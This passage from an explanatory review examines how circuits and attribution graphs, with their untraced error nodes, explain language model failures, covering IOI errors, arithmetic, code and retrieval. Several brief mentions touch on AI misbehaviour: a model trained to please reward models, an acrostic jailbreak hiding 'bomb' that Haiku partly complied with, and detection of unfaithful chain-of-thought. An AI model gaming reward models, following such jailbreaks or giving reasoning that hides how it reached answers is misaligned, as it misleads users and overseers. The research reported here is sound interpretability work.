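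The part of the model that Wang and colleagues' circuit leaves out thus contained a cause of many of the model's failures. The repaired circuit has 89 nodes, more than three times as many as the original, and still doesn't reproduce 56 of the 225 failures. Reproducing an answer also doesn't prove that the circuit reached it the same way the model did, and Zhang and colleagues regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

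### How the missing heads changed the answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to determine what the added nodes do in the 137 newly reproduced failures. One example is the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but the model prefers "Courtney". The original circuit gives "Sara", and the enlarged one gives "Courtney".

In failures like this, the added nodes give the S-inhibition heads information about the rest of the sentence, including the object. These heads normally make the name movers avoid the repeated name, but the extra information changes the signal they send to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

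To test this route, Zhang and colleagues inserted the changed signal from the enlarged circuit into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, without altering the keys or values. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. It already had the heads needed to produce the wrong answer but lacked the input that made them do so.

They tested the object separately by making the added heads read its position as if the word there were "snack". The enlarged circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. So the object acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, but the other 39 corrections must have come about in another way. It is still unknown which property of a bone matters.

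The other omitted computation changes the name movers' keys instead of their queries. Five heads in the first layer, together with later MLPs, change how the model represents the correct name. The ordinary name movers then retrieve this name less, and the negative name movers, which lower its logit, retrieve it more. Inserting only the correct name's changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 failures. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none. Since the query change reproduced 120 failures, at least 18 failures can be reproduced by either change alone.

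Wang and colleagues had not followed this route because they reasoned that the name movers' keys at the correct name, which comes early in the sentence, probably contain little information specific to the task. This was a sensible simplification for studying how the model gets the right answer, but it left out part of the explanation for its errors.

The object also plays no role in their account, in which the model only has to find the name that is not repeated. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already found that disagreements between this circuit and the model depend on the object. They compared the two on a million individual inputs, each a prompt paired with a replacement prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which is zero when the sets are the same and grows as they differ. When the replacement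 prompt kept the same place and object, the divergence averaged 0.59 and reached 8.83 in the worst case.

In all ten of the worst cases they list for these pairs, the object was a necklace, a kiss, a basketball or a ring. They suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but a basketball is not a romantic object. In these cases the model was right and the circuit gave the giver's name, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues studied. The omitted components can therefore help the model answer correctly on some prompts and cause errors on others. Ranking prompts by KL divergence would also tend to miss the model's errors, because they are rare and often near ties, while the largest divergences occur where the model is confident.

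An object named in the prompt can also lead researchers to the wrong internal cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small complete 300 IOI prompts freely and counted anything but the right name as wrong. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Of the 24,576 sparse autoencoder features they examined in one layer, the one most strongly associated with failure had a label about cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of "keys". But setting that feature to zero did not raise the share of right answers on those 45 prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four repetitions with other random prompts, the model still had trouble with "the keys", but a different feature was most strongly associated with failure each time.

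### From circuits to attribution graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested circuits of attention heads and edges rather than transcoder graphs, and the two omit different things. In the repaired IOI circuit, all MLPs stayed active and the missing causes were in attention heads. Both omitted computations work at least partly by changing what the name movers attend to. An ordinary attribution graph of the Courtney example would probably miss this effect because its attention patterns are frozen.

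Nobody appears to have published error agreement for transcoder graphs. Measuring it on the local replacement model would be meaningless, because that model matches the original on its own prompt by construction. A test would have to remove or replace the error nodes and the pruned nodes, then check whether the remaining nodes still produce the wrong answer.

The closest existing measurements compare replacement models that run without the correction for reconstruction loss. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that such a model should explain behaviour on its own, and that disturbing it should have the same effect as disturbing the original. It therefore measures how closely the whole replacement model's outputs match the original's, as well as the loss at each layer. Like the next-token tests discussed earlier, it does not report wrong answers separately.

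Some circuit research excludes wrong answers. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) checks whether the circuit and the model give the same token. This check would work equally well on wrong answers, but the paper's test on GPT-2 small uses only prompts that the model answered validly.

Circuits built from features can overshoot the model, as the Edge Pruning circuits did. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) traced how a small model, Pythia-70m, handles sentences that at first suggest a wrong reading. For one type of sentence, the feature circuit's faithfulness was 3.48, meaning it preferred the correct reading over three times as strongly as the model did. For another type, it was 0.20. These are averages, so they don't show what the circuits did on the prompts the model got wrong.

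It is hard to predict whether attribution graphs would do better or worse than the circuits Zhang and colleagues tested. A researcher builds a graph for one prompt and traces back from the wrong token, so the graph should include whatever favoured that token. The tested circuits, however, had to work for a whole task, and on IOI the model was nearly always right. But leaving out the reconstruction loss could change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied, so a fair test would have to include right answers with equally small margins.

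## What interventions prove when part of the cause is untraced

The circuit tests remove everything outside an explanation, whereas researchers testing attribution graphs usually change something inside it. They suppress or boost the graph's most influential features in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted. If a wrong answer disappears, those features can affect it. But the untraced part stays active during the test, so it may also have contributed to the wrong answer, and the effect of the intervention may even have passed through that untraced part.

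### How researchers change a feature

Ameisen and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor and add the resulting change to the MLP outputs that the feature writes to. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a factor of −1 reverses it. They leave the rest of each MLP output unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and keep attention patterns frozen.

One test examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not always what it would change to.

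Because cross-layer features write to several layers, a simple intervention can apply the same effect twice. If a researcher adds the change at layers 2 and 3 while the model runs, the change at layer 2 may already have produced part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, clamp the model to these values, and let it compute normally only after the last layer in the range.

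Constrained patching guarantees that some predictions come true. Suppose feature A contributes +1.5 to feature B's input. If the clamped range ends where B reads its input, removing A lowers that input by 1.5, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that only knock-on effects are a real test. If A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the wrong token, the informative results are the changes in C and in the token.

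Clamping also blocks some indirect effects. If the clamped range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 may change, but the clamped values overwrite its effect on the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5. This can help locate an effect. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond, so suppressing them should affect the output less when the range extends into those layers. But if this prediction holds, it shows only that the effect passes through the later MLPs. Clamping fixes their whole output, so it can't separate the effect of the features there from that of the reconstruction loss.

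The researcher also has to choose the range. For each group of features in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that suppressed the output most. Picking the strongest of several results makes a graph easier to confirm. They describe their validation as very coarse, because they usually change several features at once and check only the direction of the effects.

### The made-up Karpathy paper

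To explain the Karpathy citation, Lindsey and colleagues first asked Haiku which sport the invented "Michael Batkin" plays, then asked the same about the basketball player Michael Jordan. "Can't answer" features appear to be active by default when a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. On the Jordan question, "known answer" and familiar-name features suppressed the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answered. When the team boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

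Haiku credited Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. None of the "known answer" features were active on the Batson question, and activating them made the model invent a paper. Several were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question. This fits the explanation that Karpathy's familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the "known answer" and familiar-name features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

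This is fairly good evidence that the features can control whether Haiku declines, because the team changed them in both directions and on several questions. But the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' original activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

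An intervention's strength matters because a strong one can outweigh a cause that it leaves in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2. It receives +2.6 from the default features, −0.4 from the familiar-name features and −1.5 from an error node. The total is 0.7, so the feature is inactive. Setting the familiar-name features to zero raises the total to 1.1, still too low. Multiplying them by −3 instead makes their contribution +1.2 and the total 2.3, so the feature becomes active and the model declines. Removing the error node alone would also have activated the feature, with a total of 2.2, but a researcher who saw only the result of the −3 intervention might blame the familiar-name features.

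The high strengths may be needed because the transcoder splits familiarity with a name into many narrow features, of which the team found only some. Reversing those few strongly would make up for the ones they missed, and the explanation would be right but incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions generally capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym example, reversing the features that promote an A as the next letter had little effect at a factor of −1 but a visible one at −5. That group contained a single feature, while the group for D contained six. The need for a high factor alone does not show whether the missing part consists of similar features or of something else.

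Reporting the output at several strengths would help, especially at zero. If removing the features without reversing them had made Haiku decline, that would show its answer depended on them at their actual level of activity.

### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Boosting a feature that favours the right answer is weaker evidence still. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a model reached −42 instead of −41 in an arithmetic problem. A classifier trained on graph statistics flagged the faulty step and suggested that it lacked a strong signal for multiplication. The researchers boosted a multiplication feature just before that step, and the model reached the right answer. This shows that a stronger multiplication signal would have been enough to correct the answer, but not why the signal was weak. The reason could lie in an error node or in the attention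 patterns. The fivefold boost to the accountant features in Hanna and Ameisen's study leaves the same question open.

Suppressing a feature is a more direct test, but the result can be hard to interpret when several causes act together. Suppose a feature and an error node each add 1.5 to the lead of the wrong token, and everything else subtracts 2.0, so the wrong token leads by 1.0. Removing either contribution changes the lead to −0.5 and corrects the answer, so fixing the error by suppressing the feature does not rule out an equally important cause in the error node. If everything else subtracts only 1.0, the lead is 2.0, and removing either contribution still leaves the wrong token ahead by 0.5. The feature then seems not to matter, although it contributes as much as before.

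An intervention may also have only a partial effect, even when researchers know how the model was trained. The model trained at Anthropic to please reward models often followed a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself. Its training documents listed such rhymes among reward models' preferences, but nobody had trained it directly to write them. Inhibiting the features for reward-model biases reduced the probability of a rhyme like this from about 48% to 12%. The remaining 12% could come from related features the researchers missed or from the unexplained residue.

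An intervention can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a patch can reproduce an output through "disconnected" and "dormant" components. For example, a model's activations might contain two numbers. The first is +1 on prompts the model gets wrong and −1 on prompts it gets right, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the answer but is 0 on all normal prompts. If a researcher picks a direction that weights both numbers equally and copies the activation along it from a wrong run into a right one, the pair changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now active and produces the wrong answer, although neither number normally causes it. Strong steering carries a similar risk because it can push activations to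 values that ordinary prompts never produce.

Freezing attention can reverse the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Haiku began to comply, but started its next sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promoted "However". When the team set these features to zero with attention patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. So the features seem to enable the refusal largely by changing attention, which the graph leaves out. A researcher who ran only the frozen version would have concluded that they affect little more than the wording.

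### How well a graph predicts disturbances

Individual case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the predictions more broadly. In an ablation test, they clamped three layers for each feature they removed, starting at the layer where the feature reads its input, and measured the relative change in later features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

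A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph useful for choosing experiments, but the ranks share only about half their variation. The method probably guarantees some of the agreement, because direct effects under constrained patching have to match.

A second test compares the whole local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way at a single token position, by pushing the activations in a random direction, pushing them in a direction that a feature reads, or changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations to isolate the resulting change, then compared that change between the two models.

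One layer later, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. Even with the best possible size, a change with a cosine of 0.8 would leave a squared difference of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the mismatch seems to be in direction. Both measures got worse over further layers. The directions diverged gradually, while the sizes could become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors in normalisation cause the errors in size. In the original model, these factors change with the disturbance and can dampen it.

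The test froze attention patterns in both models, so it did not measure differences that would arise through attention. Its main implication for wrong answers is that a graph's predictions are more reliable near the intervention. If the graph places the cause of a mistake at an early layer, many layers before the output, its prediction is less likely to match the final answer, and an intervention is more necessary.

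Strong interventions are also harder to predict, for a mathematical reason. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines predictions that multiply a change δ in an activation a by the gradient of some output measure M. The prediction misses the real effect by

M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M · δ ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. A smaller cubic remainder follows. The predicted effect grows in proportion to δ, but the main part of the miss grows with its square. If a gradient predicts a change of 1.0 and misses by 0.1, then an intervention five times as strong has a predicted effect of 5.0 and a miss of about 2.5. The paper concerns neurons, attention heads and positions in the residual stream rather than transcoder features. But an attribution graph also relies on weights that it takes from one undisturbed run, so the same difficulty applies once an effect passes through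 the original model's nonlinear parts.

### The reconstruction loss changes too

The graph holds its error nodes constant, but the real reconstruction loss changes when a researcher intervenes upstream. Karl Li measured how much this matters for sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

Most of the autoencoders in the study use a TopK rule. They give every feature a score, keep the k highest positive scores as activations and set the rest to zero. For the small language model Pythia-70M, they keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. An attribution graph assumes that an intervention leaves this selection unchanged. Li found that setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases, and multiplying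 a feature by 4 changed it in at least 95%. The assumption therefore fails most often for the strong interventions that researchers rely on to change an answer.

A small change in scores can have a large effect on the selected features. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so their activations are 5.0, 3.0 and 0. An intervention changes the scores to 4.8, 2.8 and 3.0. The true activations are now 4.8, 0 and 3.0, but a graph that keeps the old selection predicts 4.8, 2.8 and 0. It misses both the feature that left the selection and the one that entered. When the selection changed in the autoencoders Li tested, such features accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

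Li proposes a "margin graph" to correct this. If p stands for the original scores and Δp for their predicted changes, the new activations are

TopK(p + Δp)

so the graph applies the selection rule again after the intervention. The name refers to a feature's margin, the distance its score has to move before it enters or leaves the selection. On the autoencoders for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, selecting again reduced the median miss from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The advantage shrank when Li removed several features together, as researchers do with supernodes. With all 16 selected features removed at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the ordinary graph (0.670 against 0.631).

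Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model, kept the old reconstruction loss and measured how far the logit difference between two verb forms was from its true value after the intervention. The results cover 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect:

| Feature activations written back | Average miss, in logits |
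|---|---|
| Ordinary graph | 0.146 |
| Ordinary graph plus randomly chosen features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The poor result for the exact activations shows that the old loss is the problem. When one feature replaces another in the selection, the reconstruction jumps from one direction to the other, however small the intervention. The model's real activation barely moves, so the reconstruction loss must jump the opposite way. Across the TopK autoencoders, the entering and leaving features alone produced a median change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one, and the change in the loss cancelled the excess. The margin graph correctly includes the jump in the features but omits the matching jump in the loss. The ordinary graph omits both, which happens to work better.

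An error node's content can therefore change sharply after an intervention just because the autoencoder now describes nearly the same activation with different features. Researchers still have a good reason to keep the original reconstruction error during an intervention. As *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) explains for its own experiments with sparse autoencoders, without that error the imperfect reconstruction would degrade the model even before the researcher changed a feature. But keeping the original error is accurate only while the intervention is small enough to leave the error almost unchanged.

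The findings may apply less strongly to attribution graphs made with transcoders. The output test covers one pair of autoencoders and one grammatical task, and the size of the effect depends on the selection rule. In autoencoders that keep every positive score, features enter or leave at an activation of zero, without a jump, and features that entered or left made up only 5% of the squared change. Li did not measure the kind of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, which is an intermediate case. Each feature jumps when it crosses its own threshold, but features do not compete for a fixed number of places.

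When an intervention repairs a wrong answer, the changing loss also makes it unclear how the repair happened. The original model runs normally after the clamped layers, so suppressing the feature can affect the output through later computations that no transcoder feature captures. A graph could then predict the repair correctly but show the wrong route. A researcher could test for this by repeating the intervention with the later losses held at their original values and checking whether the repair disappears. But Li's results make this test hard to interpret, because combining new features with an old loss can produce activations that the model would never have reached.

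### Interventions on the error nodes

A more direct approach is to change the error nodes themselves. The simplest test removes them all, but a model can fail without them for many reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that removing them on ten samples raised the average KL divergence from 0.0014 to 46.96. This shows that the features alone cannot reproduce the outputs, but not which error nodes matter.

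Swapping is more specific. A researcher takes a prompt on which the model fails and a closely matched one on which it succeeds, with the same number of tokens. At a chosen layer and position, the MLP's output is the transcoder's estimate plus the loss, so the researcher can replace either part with its counterpart from the other prompt. On the failing prompt, the lead of the wrong token might then look like this, with invented numbers:

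| | Loss from the failing prompt | Loss from the passing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the failing prompt | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Features from the passing prompt | +0.3 | −1.2 |

Replacing only the loss corrects the answer, while replacing only the features does not, so the difference that matters at this layer is mainly in the part the graph can't explain. The reverse test inserts the failing prompt's loss into the passing prompt. If that produces the same wrong answer, the case is much stronger, because it shows that the loss can cause the mistake as well as being needed for it.

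Several controls would be necessary. Swapping in a loss from an unrelated prompt might also change the answer, simply by disrupting the model, so the matched swap has to work better than an unrelated one of the same size. Repeating the swaps on right answers with equally small leads would show how easily any swap reverses a close decision. Near the output, the loss may only pass on an answer that earlier layers have already determined, so a successful swap there would be weak evidence of where the mistake began. Even a clear result would locate the cause at a layer and position without revealing what the loss represents.

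No published study seems to have swapped error nodes between failing and passing prompts. The general approach can work, since Zhang and colleagues reproduced many of GPT-2 small's failures by swapping attention signals. The nearest test of layer outputs is in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, which studies language models that write a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse. Just before the model wrote the sign, the researchers replaced one component's output with its average from other runs. Inserting the average from correct runs repaired none of the mistakes, as they had predicted. The layers that push the model towards the sign it writes have much the same output in correct and wrong runs, so exchanging that output changes almost nothing.

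Inserting the average from wrong runs into correct ones changed the correct sign's lead in one model, but the lead was too large for the answer to flip. Another model did not respond in either direction. The same swap at middle layers had no effect. A component can therefore contribute strongly to a wrong answer without being the place where the mistake arose, and the same could be true of an influential error node. The study does not show whether it is, because it swapped whole outputs, which include both the part a transcoder would capture and the part it would miss. Averaging also removes whatever was peculiar to a single run, so if an unusual detail in one prompt caused the mistake, only a swap with the individual vectors from a closely matched prompt could reveal it.

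## What studies of model failures report about the untraced part

Swapping activations tests the cause of one wrong answer at a time. Some researchers have instead built graphs for hundreds or thousands of wrong outputs and compared them with graphs of correct ones. These comparisons could show whether the untraced part is larger for wrong outputs. So far, researchers have mainly used them to predict which outputs are wrong, and have published few figures on the untraced part.

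### Predicting faulty reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, researchers at Meta had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work step by step through arithmetic expressions, true-or-false logic expressions, and school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They built an attribution graph for each step and reduced it to statistics such as the number of active features, the density of the edges, and the total and average influence of the error nodes. They then trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from these statistics.

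The main measure of the classifier's accuracy was AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| | Arithmetic | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 155,434 | 126,624 | 8,737 |
| Share of faulty steps | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of the graph classifier | 92.5% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
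| AUROC of the best other method | 76.5% | 58.8% | 62.6% |

The graph classifier beats the other methods, which use the model's output probabilities or its activations, on every task, but it would make a poor alarm. On arithmetic, a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps also flags 37% of correct ones. Because faulty steps are so rare, about 97 of every 100 flagged steps would be correct.

It is unclear whether the error nodes helped the classifier. The researchers removed its inputs in three large groups, and removing the group that includes error-node influence reduced performance the most, lowering AUROC on arithmetic from 92.5% to 88.3%. But this group also includes the activations of ordinary features and their distribution across layers, and any of these could explain the drop.

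Even if error-node influence predicted faulty steps, that would not explain them, because something else could cause both. Llama's final answers were right on 94.8% of arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. If longer expressions also left more reconstruction loss, a large loss would predict mistakes without causing them. The classifier kept its lead when problems with five, seven and ten operators were tested separately, so length alone does not explain that lead. Other kinds of difficulty, such as unusual numbers, could still have the same effect. The influence statistic also seems to be unsigned, in which case the error nodes may even have favoured the right token.

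The classifier may also be detecting effects of the mistake. By default, the researchers traced back from the last token of the finished step, so the graph explains what the model was about to write after it had already made the mistake. When they traced from the end of the previous step instead, AUROC fell to 86.0% on arithmetic and stayed about the same on GSM8K. Much of the signal exists before the mistake, but on arithmetic some of it seems to appear only afterwards.

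The signs of failure also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached an AUROC of only 57.0% on GSM8K, and one trained on logic reached 44.4%, worse than guessing. If a large residue were a general sign of faulty reasoning, the classifiers should have transferred better.

The researchers also repaired two mistakes by changing one feature in each case. In the previous section's example, they boosted a multiplication feature. In the other, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. After the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

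This is better evidence than the boost, but a last-layer feature may mostly pass on a result from earlier layers. The repair does not show what activated the feature, and its inputs could have included error nodes. The paper presents both repairs as exploratory and gives no success rate over a larger set of mistakes.

### Wrong code and misused evidence

*CodeCircuit* applied the same approach to programs written by Gemma-2-2B, treating each line as a step. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 79.9% for Python, 72.2% for C++ and 68.1% for Java, while no other method exceeded 59.1%. The paper also proposes a measure of the residue:

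η = Σ |edges from error nodes| / Σ |edges from features|

According to the paper, a high ratio means that opaque heuristics, rather than interpretable steps, produced the line. The paper also treats the influence of error nodes as a proxy for the model's uncertainty. Neither reading follows from the measure. The ratio can be high just because the transcoder has no feature for an unusual variable name, even if the model's computation is orderly and its output certain. The paper never tests the classifier without the error-node inputs. The appendix's list of inputs omits the ratio and includes only the influence of error nodes that survived pruning.

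The labels in *CodeCircuit* make it harder to connect a graph to a mistake. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked the code and had to mark the first line that violated the task's requirements, and every line after it, as wrong. The Meta researchers instead discarded everything after the first faulty step. Some of *CodeCircuit*'s "wrong" lines may therefore follow soundly from an earlier mistake, and the classifier could gain accuracy by recognising that a line comes late in a program. Its AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. The paper attributes this to richer internal activity in longer programs, but the labelling rule could also have contributed.

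*CodeCircuit* describes one repair in detail. In a binary search, the model wrote "high = mid" where it needed "high = mid - 1", which can make the program loop forever. Suppressing one middle-layer feature made the model write the correct line. *CodeCircuit* interprets this feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic, but the repair shows only that the feature affects this line.

A model can also answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the information it needs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. In one example, they asked Llama-3 8B Instruct which character in the film *Country Strong* is played by the singer who performed "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line. The model named the singer, Tim McGraw, instead of his character, James Canter.

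Guo and colleagues compared the graphs of 500 wrong and 500 right answers for each of three sets of questions. They combined all the features at each token position, so the graphs show how tokens influence one another. Graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer edges, and their influence was concentrated on a few tokens. The researchers conclude that the model processed the evidence less deeply for wrong answers. They found a similar pattern in Qwen-3 8B.

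Reconstruction loss could produce the same pattern. Suppose information from a retrieved sentence passes through five features on its way to the answer. If the transcoder misses the third, the path stops at an error node, and the graph looks shallower than the computation was. Wrong answers with more reconstruction loss would then tend to have shorter paths, even if the model had processed the evidence just as deeply. Guo and colleagues do not report error-node influence, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. The path and edge statistics in *CodeCircuit* and the Meta study have the same weakness.

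Guo and colleagues also tested a repair on 667 questions whose prompts mixed useful and irrelevant passages. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In the later layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 right answers. This supports their view that the model paid too little attention to the question. But the repair changes attention, which their graphs hold fixed, so it doesn't test the graphs' edges. They also didn't compare the repair with equally large changes to other attention weights.

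Mao and colleagues traced circuits only for correct outputs but used them to diagnose failures, such as when the smallest Qwen-3 model overwrote a stored fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Their replacement models agreed with the originals on nearly every next token. The method uses the difference between circuits that choose a memory operation and circuits that handle the content. It identified the stage responsible in 76.2% of failures, only slightly more than the 73.1% identified by a language model that read the system's visible record, and it does not show what went wrong within that stage. Amplifying the content circuits proved unreliable in the full system, so the team uses circuits to diagnose failures but not to repair them.

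An incomplete graph could also produce a false diagnosis. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They compare the written steps with circuits traced from the model and treat a large mismatch as a sign of such reasoning. To save computation, they trace only a few selected tokens per sentence, and their definition of an attribution graph has no error nodes. A mismatch could therefore come from a computation that the circuits miss, even if the written reasoning is faithful.

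### Benchmark failures traced without transcoders

Tan and colleagues build their graphs by relevance propagation. Each node is the model's whole activation at one layer and position, and its relevance is how much it contributes to the wrong token's lead. The method can handle prompts of more than 12,000 tokens, but a node does not show what the activation represents.

The researchers took agent failures from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and failures in instruction following, coding and mathematics from one with 0.6 billion. For each usable failure, they first made a heat map showing which prompt tokens counted for or against the wrong output. They turned to an attribution graph only if the heat map gave no clue to the cause.

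Tan and colleagues found that heat maps were enough to explain most usable failures in instruction following, coding and agent tasks. One prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, but the small model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the prompt had not made the comma less likely, although it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. This pattern, too little weight on a relevant token, was the most common one on all four benchmarks.

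The heat map shows that the instruction had little effect, so it is unlikely that the model gave it full weight and something stronger overrode it. But it does not show why the effect was small, which someone trying to fix the model would need to know.

Graphs explained some of the remaining failures. In one prompt, the model had to "First repeat the request" and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" again instead of opening the brackets. The heat map showed strong influences in both directions. In the graph, the influence of the brackets overtook that of "First" at layer 16, but later layers added more influence from "First", which won by 5.25 logits. The graph does not show what those later layers computed.

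Many of the mathematics failures stayed unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining this would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, whereas each of their nodes covers a whole activation.

Whether a heat map or graph explains a failure is also partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on 71% of the instruction-following failures, 50% of the mathematics failures and 47% of the coding failures. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding failures.

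A masking test gave clearer support for the rankings of prompt tokens. In 60 randomly chosen failures, masking the prompt tokens ranked most influential always made the model switch away from its wrong output token, after 1.7 masked tokens on average. A simpler gradient method needed 3.7 masked tokens and failed in a few cases. However, the test counted a switch as a success even if the new output was also wrong, and Tan and colleagues report no comparison with masking randomly chosen tokens.

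Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the small model's instruction-following failures. In the corrected cases, the prompt's instructions counted more strongly against the wrong token, while in the others the heat maps looked much the same at every size. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reason. However, the method partly guarantees this result. The contributions divide up the wrong token's lead, so their total should generally turn negative when that lead does. Only how the change is spread over the prompt is informative.

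Tan and colleagues computed a residue in their graphs for 23 failures that the heat maps did not explain. They took the relevance at the last position in each layer and subtracted the contributions from all other positions. The remainder was largest, relative to the contributions of other tokens, in the early layers. They call it "self bias" and interpret it as a bias inside the model. But by their formula, it also includes whatever the last position carried up from its own lower layers, and it probably includes pruned edges and relevance lost during propagation. A large remainder is therefore weak evidence that the model was biased.

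They also tried to sort these 23 failures into types by the structure of their graphs. How relevance built up across layers was almost unrelated to where it came from, and no single grouping captured both. A classifier that separates wrong outputs from right ones might not distinguish one kind of mistake from another.

### What the papers report

The table compares the four studies that traced wrong outputs:

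| | *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | *CodeCircuit* | Guo and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | faulty steps in logic and maths | faulty lines of code | wrong answers despite retrieved text | wrong tokens on four benchmarks |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3 8B, Qwen-3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B and 4B |
| Error-node influence | classifier input, effect not isolated | classifier input, effect not isolated | not reported | no error nodes |
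| Replacement or completeness score | not reported | not reported | not reported | not applicable |
| Pruning threshold | 80% of influence | 80% of influence (nodes) | not reported | 85% of relevance between each pair of layers (edges) |
| Fidelity on the failing prompts | not reported | not reported | not reported | no replacement model; masking test on 60 failures |
| Cases left out | steps after the first faulty one; steps with disputed labels | prompts over 550 characters | not reported | 59% to 83% of failures |

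The missing figures would take little extra work to produce. The two classifier studies already calculated error-node influence for every step or line, and they could have reported its average for right and wrong outputs. Guo and colleagues could have done the same for their 500 wrong and 500 right answers per dataset. Comparing replacement scores would show whether wrong answers leave more of the influence untraced, an idea that so far rests mostly on conjecture.

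The Meta study states that its results depend on how faithful the transcoders are, but it does not report how often the transcoders alone would have led to the same wrong step. Measuring this would take an extra run of the model.

### Failures that never get a graph

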